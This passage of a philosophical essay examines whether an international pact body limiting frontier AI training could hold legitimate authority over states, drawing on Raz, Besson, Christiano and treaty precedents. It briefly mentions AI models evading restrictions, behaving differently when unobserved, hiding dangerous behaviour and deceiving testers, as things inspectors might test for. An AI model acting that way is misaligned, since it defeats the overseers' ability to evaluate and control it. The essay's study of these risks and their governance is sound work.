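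Placani also complains that Raz never fully explains "right reason", although subjects must judge whether an authority brings them closer to it. She adds, following Martin, that the pre-emption thesis bars subjects from acting on the reasons they would need to examine in order to judge. But patients can follow a doctor's prescription and ask months later whether they and the doctor's other patients got better. Governments could similarly obey a body's orders and still review its results every few years. They don't need a theory of right reason to count it as a failure if the body clears a model that then helps someone make a pathogen. They would find it much harder to agree on how many medicines a pause would have to delay to be a mistake.

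### When nobody has sufficient grounds

Peter (2020), in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, distinguishes theories that base legitimacy on citizens' wills, on beliefs about what should be done, and on the facts about what should be done. Scherz thinks Raz's theory is best understood as belief-based, so that legitimacy depends on sufficiently justified beliefs. Peter objects to such theories that on many political questions, perhaps most, nobody has sufficiently justified beliefs about what to do. The questions are complex, and reasonable people disagree about them without having made a mistake or ignored the evidence. Peter does think we can know that some decisions are illegitimate, such as a decision to promote slavery or genocide.

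Peter's own view is a hybrid, in which justified beliefs come first and people's wills decide where such beliefs are unavailable. She later developed this into the Epistemic Accountability conception, on which legitimacy depends partly on how decision-makers respond to evidence about what there is most reason to do. Ignoring new safety research would therefore count against a pact body's legitimacy, even if every member state still supported the body.

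The best reply for a Razian is that one can know whom to follow without knowing what to do. We may know which of two weather services has been right more often, even though we can't know whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three weeks from now. Similarly, a government could be unsure whether a training run is dangerous and still know that the pact's inspectors make fewer mistakes about such runs than its own scientists.

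The reply depends on having results to compare. Weather services find out every day whether they were right, but nobody will ever find out whether a canceled training run would have caused a catastrophe. No result would settle a dispute about how to value lost economic growth against safety, either. So Peter's objection has more force against the pact body's decisions that can't be checked against results.

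### Three things a government would have to assess

A government applying Raz's test to a pact has to ask whether the danger is real, whether the pact reduces it, and whether the treaty body judges better than the government's own experts. A government could be convinced of the danger and still have good reason to doubt that the body knows what to do about it, though campaigners often argue only the first point and assume the other two follow.

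Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, draws on papers about managing extreme AI risks and also on one that treats talk of existential risk as part of AI hype. Some skeptics reject the question. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes the premises of opposing views of AI risk, attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen the view that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable, and contradictory because they imagine systems clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow rules blindly. If the danger were untestable, no inquiry could show that a body was good at detecting it. But parts of it can be tested, such as whether a model gets around restrictions or behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

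Forecasts of how fast AI will advance differ just as much. The 2025 position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* contrasts experts who claim AI will entirely displace human labor by 2027 with others who expect it to be a very important but normal technology. A government could accept the faster forecast and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, but it would have less time to check that judgment.

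How far outsiders can check the danger depends on what they are allowed to see. A government that relies on an AI company's published reports may not be able to tell what the company left out, or whether its tests would have caught a serious problem. This supports giving a pact body inspection rights. But even inspectors with full access might find no sign of danger without being able to show that there is none. And if a model is safe only because it cannot yet do much, a government would need to repeat the inquiry for a more capable successor.

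Whether the pact would reduce the danger is a separate question, partly about engineering and partly about politics. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training computation would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. If better algorithms made each unit of computation three times as useful every year, then after three years a training run at the limit would match one that had used 27 times as much computation at the start. A government might reasonably conclude that the pact would help for two years and do little afterward unless someone lowered the limit.

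How a government's own experts compare with the body's inspectors depends on the country. A country without a large AI laboratory may have a dozen scientists who have never worked on a frontier training run, and it could easily learn that the inspectors know more. The United States or China might have people who know more than the inspectors about their own country's models. But those people would know less than the inspectors about the other country's models, and a ministry that wants a training run to continue may also put pressure on them.

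Some directives don't depend on this comparison. A body can set a common reporting date without knowing more than its members. The members only need to be able to find out that the others are observing the date. For a limit on training runs, they can find this out through monitoring and partly check it with their own satellites.

### How a new body could show that it is reliable

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reads Raz as requiring subjects only to assess an authority's track record, not to understand its reasoning. A new pact body has no track record, and for catastrophes it may never have an informative one. Suppose it approves 100 runs and none causes a catastrophe. The chance of that result would be about 90% if each run carried a 0.1% risk, and about 37% if each carried a 1% risk. A government that had considered the two risk levels equally likely would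 still have to give the 1% level odds of roughly two to five.

The body could build a record much faster on smaller questions. Before each run, it could predict, for example, whether the model would be able to find flaws in widely used software, and national scientists could make their own predictions. Members could also train models with a hidden dangerous behavior and see whether the inspectors found it. If the inspectors were right in 5 of the 7 cases where they disagreed with the national scientists, this would be weak evidence that they were better, because if the two teams were equally good, the inspectors would still do at least that well about 23% of the time. If they were right in 25 of 35, that chance would be under 1%. The body could run these tests during a trial year in which its orders were only advice.

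Such tests would show skill at the questions asked, which might not be the skill that prevents catastrophes. An inspector who finds every planted flaw may still miss one that nobody thought to plant. Finke also expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing a limit, whatever its purpose, and they would presumably work just as hard to satisfy an inspector's checklist. Publishing the methods would let outside scientists repeat the tests but would also help companies prepare for them. A body could partly avoid this problem by publishing each test after retiring it.

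Scientific panels could help too, depending on who sits on them and what they have to decide. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. Of those whose region was recorded, 79% were from North America or Europe, 8% were from Asia, and two people were from Africa. The Kenyan or Chinese government could reasonably ask whether a panel with a similar makeup would judge its interests well, even if the survey's conclusions are right.

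Finke discusses a council of experts that would decide when to relax a pact's limits. If the council were asked for the overall probability of catastrophe over 25 years, it might disagree with a member government because that government gives more weight to unemployment and less to rogue AI, or is more willing to take risks. Such a disagreement would not show which of them knew more. Finke's alternative is to ask the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved particular safety problems chosen in advance. Narrow questions are easier to check but may miss the danger that matters. Among the qualities of a condition for relaxing limits, Finke ranks accuracy first, the preservation of sovereignty second, and verifiability third. The knowability condition is a reason to rank verifiability higher, because on Raz's view a body whose judgments were excellent but impossible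 to check would have no authority.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* presents a more hopeful view of panels. It notes that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change built a consensus through sustained effort. It also cites an earlier edition of the international safety report, which found broad agreement that the risk of releasing AI models openly should be judged by how much it adds to existing risks, although experts disagreed about the amount. Such agreement would help a pact body because people who accept the same measure can later find out which of them was wrong.

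Raz thinks that people who identify with their country may rightly trust its institutions and accept its government's authority on evidence that would not otherwise be enough. A pact body is less likely to benefit from such trust, because few people identify with an inspectorate, and states that regard each other as rivals have little reason to give a joint one the benefit of the doubt. The body's case for authority would also weaken if it came to rely on AI systems far more capable than its staff to judge other AI systems. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that a large enough gap in capability threatens people's ability to evaluate an authority's performance for themselves.

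### Does disagreement about the risk defeat authority?

Experts can disagree widely about a risk and still agree about what to do, provided their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold for acting. In the earlier prudential calculation, which assumed a 20% chance that a rival would build an equally dangerous system anyway, stopping was worthwhile if the risk was above 0.125%. By that calculation, a scientist who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 10% should both support a pause. When the government also counted foreign lives, at a tenth of the weight of domestic ones, the threshold fell to about one in 13,500.

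Raz's rule about how far an authority's field extends explains how disagreement can narrow authority without defeating it. Suppose we would do better by following an authority on safety at work. If its field were stretched to include safety at home, we might still do better overall by following it, even though we know more than it does about our own kitchens. Raz's solution is that a body has authority over a field if it meets the conditions for the field as a whole and there is no identifiable part where we could know that it fails them.

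It therefore matters whether a doubt concerns the whole field or part of it. If governments cannot find out whether a pact body is better than they are at AI policy in general, it has no authority over that field as a whole. But if they can find out that it is better at interpreting tests of large models, a government that doubts its results for one kind of model is still bound by them, unless the government can find out that the body does worse on that kind. So a body that has clearly mastered a narrow field can have more authority than one with a broad field and a disputed record.

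Disagreement inside the body also matters. Suppose a panel of thirteen votes on whether a run is dangerous, and each member judges independently with a 60% chance of being right. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority in a seven-to-six vote is 60% likely to be right, no better than a single member. In an eleven-to-two vote, it is more than 97% likely to be right. A body that published only its decisions would hide this difference from the governments bound by them. After a seven-to-six vote, a government whose own scientists were right 70% of the time would have little reason to defer to the panel's judgment of the danger. It might still have reason to follow the decision if all the member governments needed to act on the same one.

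## Must a state consent before a pact can bind it?

A government may find that a body created by a pact judges AI training runs better than its own scientists do, and still object that it never agreed to take orders from that body. This is a serious legal argument between states, and many lawyers would think it decisive. A citizen could not use it to avoid paying taxes, since hardly any country asks its citizens to consent to its laws. Raz rejects the argument when individuals make it. Most of his reasons also apply to states, but they allow consent a larger role than he suggests.

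### The traditional view

In the 1927 *Lotus* case between France and Turkey, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will". Its successor, the International Court of Justice, ruled in similar terms in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Besson (2016) quotes both rulings in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* and thinks that practice still follows them.

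Even customary law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow and accept as law, roughly fits the view that a state must consent to be bound, because a state that persistently objects to a custom is exempt from it. But a few rules, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, bind every state whether it accepts them or not.

One reason for requiring consent is sovereign equality, the principle that states have the same legal standing whatever their size. If no state is another's superior, none can give another orders, and a state must agree to a new duty before it is bound by it.

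Consent also helps weak states resist domination by a large power or a coalition, as Besson points out. If the main chip-producing countries could legislate for everyone, they might ban large training runs abroad and exempt their own. A country that can refuse to sign can at least bargain for the same exemption.

Another reason to require a state's consent is that it helps ordinary people hold a pact body to account. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, the philosopher Christiano (2015) argues that the state is still by far the most important way for ordinary people to hold large political institutions to account. Voters cannot dismiss the head of a pact body, but in a democracy they can dismiss the government that agreed to the pact. The argument is weaker where people cannot vote out their government.

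John Simmons's point that nobody has to buy a policy from even an excellent insurance company also supports requiring consent. The company's merits are a reason for it to exist, and perhaps for people to support it, but they do not give it a claim on any particular person. Likewise, a pact body with the world's best inspectors might have no claim on a state that never signed.

Simmons's exception for duties to others covers dangerous training runs, so a closer comparison is the liability insurance that many countries require of drivers. Drivers must have it because the people they might injure have a claim to protection. But they can usually choose the insurer, and a driver who wrongly goes uninsured still owes no premiums to any particular company. A duty to help prevent an AI catastrophe could leave a state some choice over which pact to join. The state would have much less choice if only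 one pact existed, or if a pact worked only when all states joined the same one.

### Raz's reply

Some critics accept Raz's conditions for authority but think a body that meets them also needs its subjects' consent. Raz begins his reply by asking what consent is supposed to be necessary for.

Consent cannot be necessary for every duty, because we have a duty to respect other people without having agreed to it. Our consent also cannot be necessary for every duty whose performance affects us. Other people's duties not to kill us and to protect the environment affect us a great deal, but they do not depend on our approval.

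Raz finds it more plausible that nobody may deliberately impose a duty on someone else without that person's consent. A pause order is an attempt to impose such a duty. But consent theorists do not say that only certain orders need consent, so they must be objecting to an order's source rather than to what it requires. Their objection is that the order makes one agent subject to the will of another. The service conception was meant to solve this moral problem, so the question is whether consent solves it better.

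According to Raz, consent creates duties only where some independent consideration gives it that effect. Someone who accepts a car as a gift can drive it away without stealing it only because the existing duty not to take other people's property allows for gifts. Such prior duties also limit what we can consent to. For example, it is doubtful that anyone can consent to become a slave.

Besson, following Hart, argues that a state's consent cannot be what makes treaties a source of law, because consent has legal effect only under the rule that agreements must be kept. If that rule also rested on consent, we would need another rule to explain why that consent counted, and so on without end.

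In the first of Raz's two examples, a host tells you that they are imposing an obligation to come to their party tomorrow, provided that you agree. You agree, and perhaps even promise to come. But the host has imposed nothing on you. They have invited you in an odd way, and you created the obligation yourself.

In the second case, someone tells you that if you agree now, you will have a duty to do whatever they tell you. If your agreement is valid, they gain power over you. Raz compares this to becoming a slave, because you were independent of the other person's will and are now subject to it whether you like it or not. This remains true even if they promise to order only what they think you should do anyway. The question was how anyone could rightly be subject to another's will, and the fact that they once agreed to it does little to answer that.

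So consent easily explains the duty to go to the party, where nobody exercises authority, but not the duty to obey the later orders. Something else would have to make consent to obey them binding. The only candidate Raz can find is that the authority will help us conform better to our reasons, and this would justify the authority without any consent. Besson, in *Law Beyond the State*, agrees that consent does not justify the authority of international law, and calls the argument that it does "long discredited".

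The last step in Raz's argument seems too quick. Suppose two neighbors have a dispute that twenty people in town would judge equally well. The neighbors choose one of the twenty as arbitrator, and her decision binds them. A decision by any of the other nineteen would not bind them, although it would have been just as good. The neighbors' agreement can explain this difference, but the arbitrator's skill cannot.

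A defender of Raz could say that the neighbors follow their reasons better by obeying her because the agreement made her the only person who could end the dispute. That may be right, but then their consent is part of why she passes the normal justification test. Raz's theory can allow this. He says that if people had a duty to obey whoever won a lottery, the winner would easily pass the test, because people would do their duty by obeying. He doesn't endorse the example, but the same reasoning should apply to promises. If a state has good reason to keep its promise to follow a pact body, it acts on that reason by following the body. Other states may have given up training runs because they relied on the promise, so the state can have reason to keep it even if the body's judgment is no better than its own.

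Raz shows that consent is not a general condition of authority and that consent alone cannot justify authority. But it may sometimes be the reason one body has authority and an equally good one does not.

### What consent can still do

Raz accepts that consent may matter in ways other than giving authority. Countries often require naturalized citizens and some officials to express their consent formally. Since the law claims authority over everybody but requires formal consent from only a few people, we can't suppose that its authority depends on that consent. Raz suspects that the requirement is meant to express some more specific attitude. He also notes that we sometimes tell people who have consented that they have only themselves to blame. A government that ratified a pact after two years of debate is in a poor position to complain that the inspections are a nuisance, even if its consent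 doesn't give the inspectors their authority.

Lefkowitz (2023), in *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law*, similarly holds that states have a moral duty to obey international law if and only if they will do better at realizing justice by following it than by acting on their own judgment. On his view, consent is valuable as a way of making law that meets this condition. In a few cases it may also be valuable in itself, as an expression of trust in the international community or a particular institution. If two rival powers ratified an AI pact, that might be such a case, since each would be letting a joint body into its most secret laboratories.

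Requiring consent could improve a pact. If a draft limit would shut down a country's weather models, its diplomats can say so before they sign, and negotiators who need their signature have a reason to listen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, some theorists also value consent because an international body cannot coordinate states unless they widely recognize it, and consent is the main way it gains that recognition. On this view, consent helps create the conditions for authority.

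Raz thinks consent theories appeal to people because they seem to turn limits imposed by others into limits we set ourselves. He thinks they fail at this, and at best make us slaves to decisions we made when we were young. For a state, a government that lost power thirty years ago may have made the decision.

He therefore considers whether orders might instead be our own because we belong to the group that makes them. If six friends take a trip together and decide as a group where to go, no outsider imposes the decisions and none of the friends makes them alone. Perhaps a legitimate authority must likewise speak for a group whose members can regard its decisions as theirs.

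Raz denies that a state has authority only over people who identify with it. Many Anglo-Irish people did not identify with Ireland, but it was still their country and its government was still theirs. It would be a sad kind of deception to tell people like them that the laws they hated were really their own commands. If the law bound only those who identified with the state, Irish law would not have bound these people, and visitors could ignore the laws of any country they entered. Raz thinks it would be good if most people identified with their political system, and he allows that an authority may have to be one with which its subjects could reasonably identify. But he thinks his own conditions already cover much of what would make identifying with it reasonable.

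A pact is even less like the friends' trip than a country is. Its members may be rivals who joined to monitor each other. When a government receives a pause order, foreign inspectors have overruled its scientists, even if the government is told that "we" decided to stop the run. If the order is legitimate, the government must obey it but need not pretend that the decision was its own.

### Fixed terms and later decisions

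Raz's two examples, which he does not apply to treaties himself, help separate two things that treaties do. A computation limit written into the text is like the party invitation, because a government that ratifies the treaty obligates itself to stay below the limit. A pause order from a treaty body is like the later commands. The two differ less in law, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, a treaty's parties must also comply with directives that its bodies issue within their powers.

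The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires a state's consent to some changes but not others. To control a new chemical, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. But Article 2(9) lets them use an "adjustment", which needs no ratification, to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, an adjustment can pass with two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they receive formal notice.

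Suppose 140 developing countries and 50 others vote. An adjustment needs 127 votes, including at least 71 from developing countries and 26 from the others, so it could bind up to 63 states that opposed it. But if every developing country and only 24 of the others voted in favor, it would fail with 164 votes. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, though governments negotiate differently when they know they could lose a vote.

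Until a 1990 amendment, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. If an AI pact had a similar rule based on computing power, any country with more than half of the members' AI chips would have a veto.

The traditional explanation is that an adjustment binds a state that voted against it because the state accepted the procedure. This is reasonable, since the parties knew which chemicals were on the list and that adjustments had to be based on scientific assessments, so they were not agreeing to obey every future order. But ratification does not explain why the majority's judgment about how fast everyone should phase out a chemical is a better guide than the dissenting state's. Explaining that requires the scientific assessments and the need for a common schedule, which are the kinds of advantage on which Raz bases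 authority.

The MIRI draft leaves much more undecided. A government that ratified it would know the initial limits, but not how many of its training runs the technical body would find worrying, or how long a pause would last. If the body stopped every large run in the country for ten years, the government could reasonably doubt that it had promised to accept that. The less a government can foresee when it ratifies, the less the case for obedience depends on its promise and the more it depends on how well the body does its job.

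A promise can also outlast the authority it helped to establish. Suppose the technical body loses its best inspectors after five years, and the members can find out that it now judges runs worse than they do. On Raz's theory, the body no longer has authority over those runs. A government might still wrong the other members by ignoring the body's next order without warning, because they have relied on its promise. But the other members could release the government from that promise, and the technical body would have no right of its own to object.

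### Disagreement about means

Christiano gives consent a larger role than Raz does, but he limits it because of what he calls morally mandatory aims, which largely match the purposes Scherz thinks states have a duty to pursue. These aims require many states to cooperate, so a state is not free to stay out in the way a person is free not to join a club. Christiano does not list AI among them, but preventing an AI catastrophe seems to qualify for the same reasons.

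He leaves room for refusal because it is very uncertain how to achieve these aims. States can agree about a danger and reasonably disagree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which Christiano co-wrote, describes a principle on which a refusal deserves respect if it is based on reasonable disagreement, but need not receive it if it is unreasonable or irrational. Scherz largely agrees, but puts the burden of proof on the refusing state, which has to show how it is contributing to the aim in some other way.

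Suppose one government wants a pact limiting the computation used in training runs. Another accepts that the danger is real, but expects better algorithms to make the limit useless within a few years, and would rather license laboratories and inspect their models. The second government could reasonably refuse to sign on that ground, but not on the ground that its head of state's brother owns the largest laboratory.

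The argument works best when different means can be used side by side. One country can fight poverty with cash payments while another builds clinics, and neither interferes with the other. But if a limit on training runs protects anyone only when all the leading AI powers observe it, a power that prefers licensing can make the limit useless to the others by refusing to join. Its preference for licensing may be reasonable, but respecting it means letting one government choose the means for everybody.

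Besson's view differs from both Raz's and Christiano's. Like Raz, she thinks that the authority of international law does not come from consent, but mainly from the law's ability to coordinate states that disagree but need to act together. However, if a democratic state refuses consent, she thinks a rule that would otherwise have bound it morally does not. She justifies this by the equal voice of the state's people. No worldwide democracy exists in which they could be outvoted fairly, and respecting their state's decision is the best available way to respect them. She relates this to Raz's independence condition.

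Besson and Christiano both allow experts to make technical decisions without fresh consent from states, provided that states have set the aims and principles and keep ultimate control. By this standard, a pause order could be acceptable if the treaty specified which test results justified a pause and members could replace officials who ignored them. Cutting the general limit on training runs by 90% would be harder to justify, because it reopens the disagreement about means that the consent requirement was meant to respect. A vote like those held under the Montreal Protocol would at least give each member a say.

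Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at first, so a middle-sized country would consent once and then have no vote on later changes. For Besson and Christiano, this should count against the pact even if the council usually chose well. On Raz's theory, the lack of a vote is a defect if it leads to worse decisions, makes them harder to check, or takes away a choice that the country should make for itself. That last condition seems to apply partly to decisions about how much economic growth to give up for a little more safety, because the inspectors' knowledge of AI models does not settle them, but not to judgments about whether a particular model is trying to deceive its testers.

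A state's earlier consent can also cease to be enough. Scherz thinks that a state that has consented should not constantly reconsider, and should withdraw its consent only if the institution fails in its purpose or violates equal autonomy. But she notes that an institution may extend its mandate beyond what states accepted. If a body created to prevent catastrophes began to decide which chatbots may give tax advice, its members would not have agreed to that by ratifying the treaty.

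### Signatures under pressure

Suppose a small country would lose 5% of its national income by staying outside a pact, because it could no longer buy AI chips, while a large country would lose only 0.1%. The large country proposes terms that would cost the small one 4%, although other terms would have cost it 1% and kept everyone just as safe. The small country signs because losing 4% is better than losing 5%. Its signature is good evidence that it prefers the pact to exclusion, but not that the terms are fair.

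According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, small and poor states typically have more to lose when negotiations fail and can send fewer experts to them. The law of treaties offers these states limited help. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. If a great power threatened to bomb a country's data centers unless it ratified a treaty, the ratification would probably be void. Lawyers generally do not think the article covers economic pressure, such as a threat to cut off a country's chip supply.

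Christiano's standard is stricter. He thinks fair negotiation rules out coercion and fraud, and also the kinds of pressure that come from great differences in economic and military power. Few AI pacts would meet this standard. The MIRI draft, for instance, reserves lawful access to large numbers of chips for its parties, so a country that produces none would lose a great deal by refusing to join. According to the encyclopedia entry, the present international system similarly may have some legitimacy on this principle, but not very much.

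Scherz agrees that unequal bargaining can spoil consent, but she worries that if we disregard the decisions of weaker states, they will lose their representation as well as their bargaining power. In the example, declaring the small country's signature void would deny it a deal that it prefers to the alternative. That is a good reason to presume, as she does, that a state's consent counts, while pressing for better terms.

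Besson also requires consent to be free, fair and informed. But in her theory consent does not create the law's authority, so invalid consent does not remove it. She says that a state remains bound if the rule is legitimate on other grounds. Taken literally, this has the odd result that a government forced to sign a good pact must obey it. She could reply that a forced signature conceals a refusal, and that a democratic state's refusal would have exempted it. But that reply seems to leave unclear whether the pact binds a government that would gladly have signed a fairer version.

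On Raz's theory, pressure to join a pact affects a state's promise more directly than it affects the pact body's authority. If the body stopped dangerous runs very reliably, even members that joined under threat would have reason to obey its pause orders. But if the large country demanded the extra 3% of national income only because the small one could not refuse, the payment does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and the dependence thesis counts against it. The small country could obey the pause orders and still rightly demand to renegotiate the payment.

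### Signatures of unelected rulers

Christiano values state consent because it makes power accountable to people, so he wants consenting states to represent their people well. A dictator's signature provides little accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that this problem is virtually unavoidable for the most important global treaties, because some of their parties are not democracies.

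In Besson's theory, only a democratic state can escape a legitimate rule by refusing it, because only a democratic state's refusal protects its citizens' equal voice. If an AI pact were legitimate on other grounds, the United States could escape the moral duty to comply by refusing to sign, but China could not. This result is hard to reconcile with Besson's earlier claim that international law does not bind a state as legitimate law when its government does not represent its people. Treating the two refusals differently would also be a poor basis for negotiation, since no Chinese government would accept that only the American refusal counted.

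Scherz's presumption that states represent their people avoids this asymmetry, because it covers undemocratic states too. But the presumption has limits, and no state can consent to purposes such as slavery or torture. Suppose a ruler asks for a clause that lets the police search any citizen's computer for undeclared AI chips, intending to use it against dissidents. The ruler's signature would not make those searches legitimate, even if the rest of the pact were sound.

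Suppose the ruler falls and an elected government tells the technical body that the people never agreed to the pact. This would be a strong objection if the body's authority rested on consent alone. But if its authority rests on protecting people in other countries, the change of government makes no difference, and the new ministers should obey a pause order. They would have a much better case for rejecting a clause in which the old ruler had given a foreign company the country's data centers in return for a private payment.

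## Does a pact bind states that refuse or withdraw?

Unlike a government that inherits a dictator's signature, a holdout (a state that refuses to join a pact) is not a member. But if Raz is right that authority does not generally depend on consent, a pact body might still have a right to order a holdout to pause a dangerous training run. That would surprise most international lawyers, because the law of treaties clearly protects states outside a treaty.

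### What a treaty can do to outsiders

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. An outsider takes on a duty only by accepting it in writing (Article 35), but is presumed to accept a right unless something indicates otherwise (Article 36). If an AI pact promised safety research to every country, an outsider could claim the research without signing anything and would have no treaty duty to report its training runs.

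Article 34 leaves members free to agree on how they will treat outsiders. If the chip-producing countries agree to sell chips only to members, their agreement puts no legal duty on a state that refuses to join, though it may hurt that state more than many duties would.

The MIRI draft relies heavily on promises of this kind. Each member must assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-member states. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The drafters say this goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose corresponding article mainly forbids helping others get nuclear weapons.

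The draft also authorizes "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes. A member may take them against any state, inside or outside the pact, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the member must first try other means, such as sanctions. The member must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

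Some of this wording goes beyond what a treaty can do. The clause describes a non-member's activities as violating the pact's articles, but a state cannot violate articles that do not apply to it. Members also agree not to regard a proper Protective Action as aggression, but this waives only their own complaints, so an attack on a non-member would need another legal basis. The draft cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack that occurs, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers even an imminent attack, let alone a training run that might go wrong.

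### Would every state that understood the danger join?

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers, "Not if they understand the threat." It argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the leaders who ordered it, so a country that understood this would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it. It concedes that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but argues that the evidence rules out such favorable odds.

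Read as a prediction, the claim depends on leaders coming to believe the argument, which the page treats as an open question. The page adds that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them. That is some evidence that isolated regimes avoid suicide. But because North Korea did build the weapons, the comparison is reassuring only if building superintelligence is like using nuclear weapons rather than like having them, which a holdout may dispute. Even a correct prediction that a state will eventually sign does not give it a duty to obey before it does.

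The claim could also mean that the state has hypothetically consented, because it would agree if it knew the facts. But if you would gladly have sold your car for $10,000 had anyone offered, a stranger still may not take it and leave the money in your mailbox. Your willingness to sell shows that the price was good, but you never agreed to the sale.

In *The Significance of State Consent*, Follesdal raises a related problem for theories that base unwritten international law on hypothetical consent. They can show that states have good reasons to comply with a rule, but not why that rule binds them rather than an equally useful one. A government that fully understood the danger might still prefer a different pact, such as one that licensed laboratories or one that gave it a vote.

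On Raz's theory, what a well-informed state would want matters only as evidence of the reasons it has. If the claim is true, every state has a very strong reason not to build superintelligence and to help stop others from building it. That is an important part of a case for authority, but it does not show that a particular pact body would help a particular holdout act on that reason.

### Duty, obedience and force

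Suppose a state that refused to join the pact approves a training run above the pact's limit. Critics might say that it is endangering other countries, that it is disobeying the pact body, or that other states are permitted to stop it by force. These claims need different arguments, and only the claim about disobedience depends on Raz's normal justification thesis.

The duty not to endanger other countries doesn't depend on any authority. It existed before the pact, and the holdout owes it to the people its training run might kill. International law contains a similar duty. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. But such a duty doesn't specify a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a government can sincerely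 believe it is complying.

The holdout has a duty to obey only if the body passes the normal justification test for that particular state and meets Raz's independence and knowability conditions. If the body's value lies in coordination, enough of the other AI powers must also follow it.

A holdout's absence from the pact can affect this test even if its lack of consent does not. Inspectors can see training code and test results inside member states, but in a holdout's territory they may have only satellite images and an estimate of a data center's power use. The holdout government's own scientists could easily be better judges of a training run there. The body might then have authority to pause a member's run but not a similar one in the holdout. This matters less for a general limit, because members can benefit from it without knowing the details of each run. A holdout could also let inspectors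 in without joining, and its duty to protect foreigners may sometimes require this.

Raz treats a government's right to use force as needing its own justification, beyond the government's being a better guide. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he imagines knocking out and locking up people who have a dangerous disease, in order to protect the public. This might be justified, but it would not be an exercise of authority, because authority involves an appeal to its subjects to comply. Authority can also exist without a right to use force. Eboo, the doctor in Hershovitz's example, may have authority over which medicine Andy takes, but that does not entitle Eboo to force the pills down Andy's throat.

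For a strike on a data center, this justification would have to cover the evidence, the alternatives and the likely consequences. Suppose a strike would kill 200 people and carry a 2% chance of a war that killed five million. The expected toll is about 100,000 deaths. If the training run had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a billion people, stopping it would prevent a million expected deaths. If the chance were one in 20,000, stopping it would prevent only 50,000, so a state that overestimated the risk twentyfold could launch a strike that did more harm than good. Even if a strike prevented more expected deaths than it caused, that alone would not justify it, since the dead might include cleaners and neighbors who had no part in the decision to train the model.

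None of this follows from comparing the holdout's scientists with the pact's inspectors. The MIRI draft also lets an individual member strike before the Executive Council has reviewed the case. The decision then depends on one government's judgment about a rival, the kind of judgment a pact body was supposed to improve on. *If Anyone Builds It* argues directly from the danger and claims that saving the human race could justify limited military action or even war. That argument may succeed if the danger is as great as the page says, but it would then justify force without showing that the holdout had disobeyed anyone.

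### Rules for every state

The UN Security Council has imposed duties on states that never accepted them by treaty. Its *Resolution 1540 (2004)* bars all states from supporting private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such activities, and control the relevant materials, borders and exports. The Council's fifteen members adopted the resolution unanimously.

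According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the resolution was only the second time the Council had made such general rules rather than responding to a particular crisis. The United States and Britain discussed early drafts before bringing in the other permanent members. Many states accepted that a treaty would take too long. But India objected that the Council was increasingly legislating for all states, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan feared that the resolution might be used to justify force. Britain replied that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision.

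The resolution called for first reports within six months. By March 2026, nearly 22 years later, 185 states had reported, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). According to a United Nations meeting record from 2025, eight had not. A report on a country's laws does not show that its customs officers enforce them. The group of experts that helps the monitoring committee had only six of its nine members, and Russia wanted stricter committee control of the group than the United States did. A full review is due by December 2027.

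Resolution 1540 is a limited precedent for binding a holdout. By joining the UN, every member had agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so states had consented to the procedure, if not to the resolution's rules. The resolution also mainly targets private groups, and no state had to give up its own weapons. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to stop companies on its territory from exceeding a limit. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

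A resolution's legal force also does not give the Council authority in Raz's sense. There is a good case for such authority behind some of Resolution 1540's rules, because a smuggler needs only one port with lax controls and no state can close that gap alone. India's question would still need an answer, since states must be able to find out whether the Council and its committee do this job well.

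Customary law can bind a state that has never expressly agreed to it, and Article 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a treaty rule to become custom. Follesdal cites the immunity of foreign heads of state as a rule that binds without express consent. Some writers say that states consent to customs tacitly, but Follesdal replies that it is hard to tell tacit consent from habit or forced submission.

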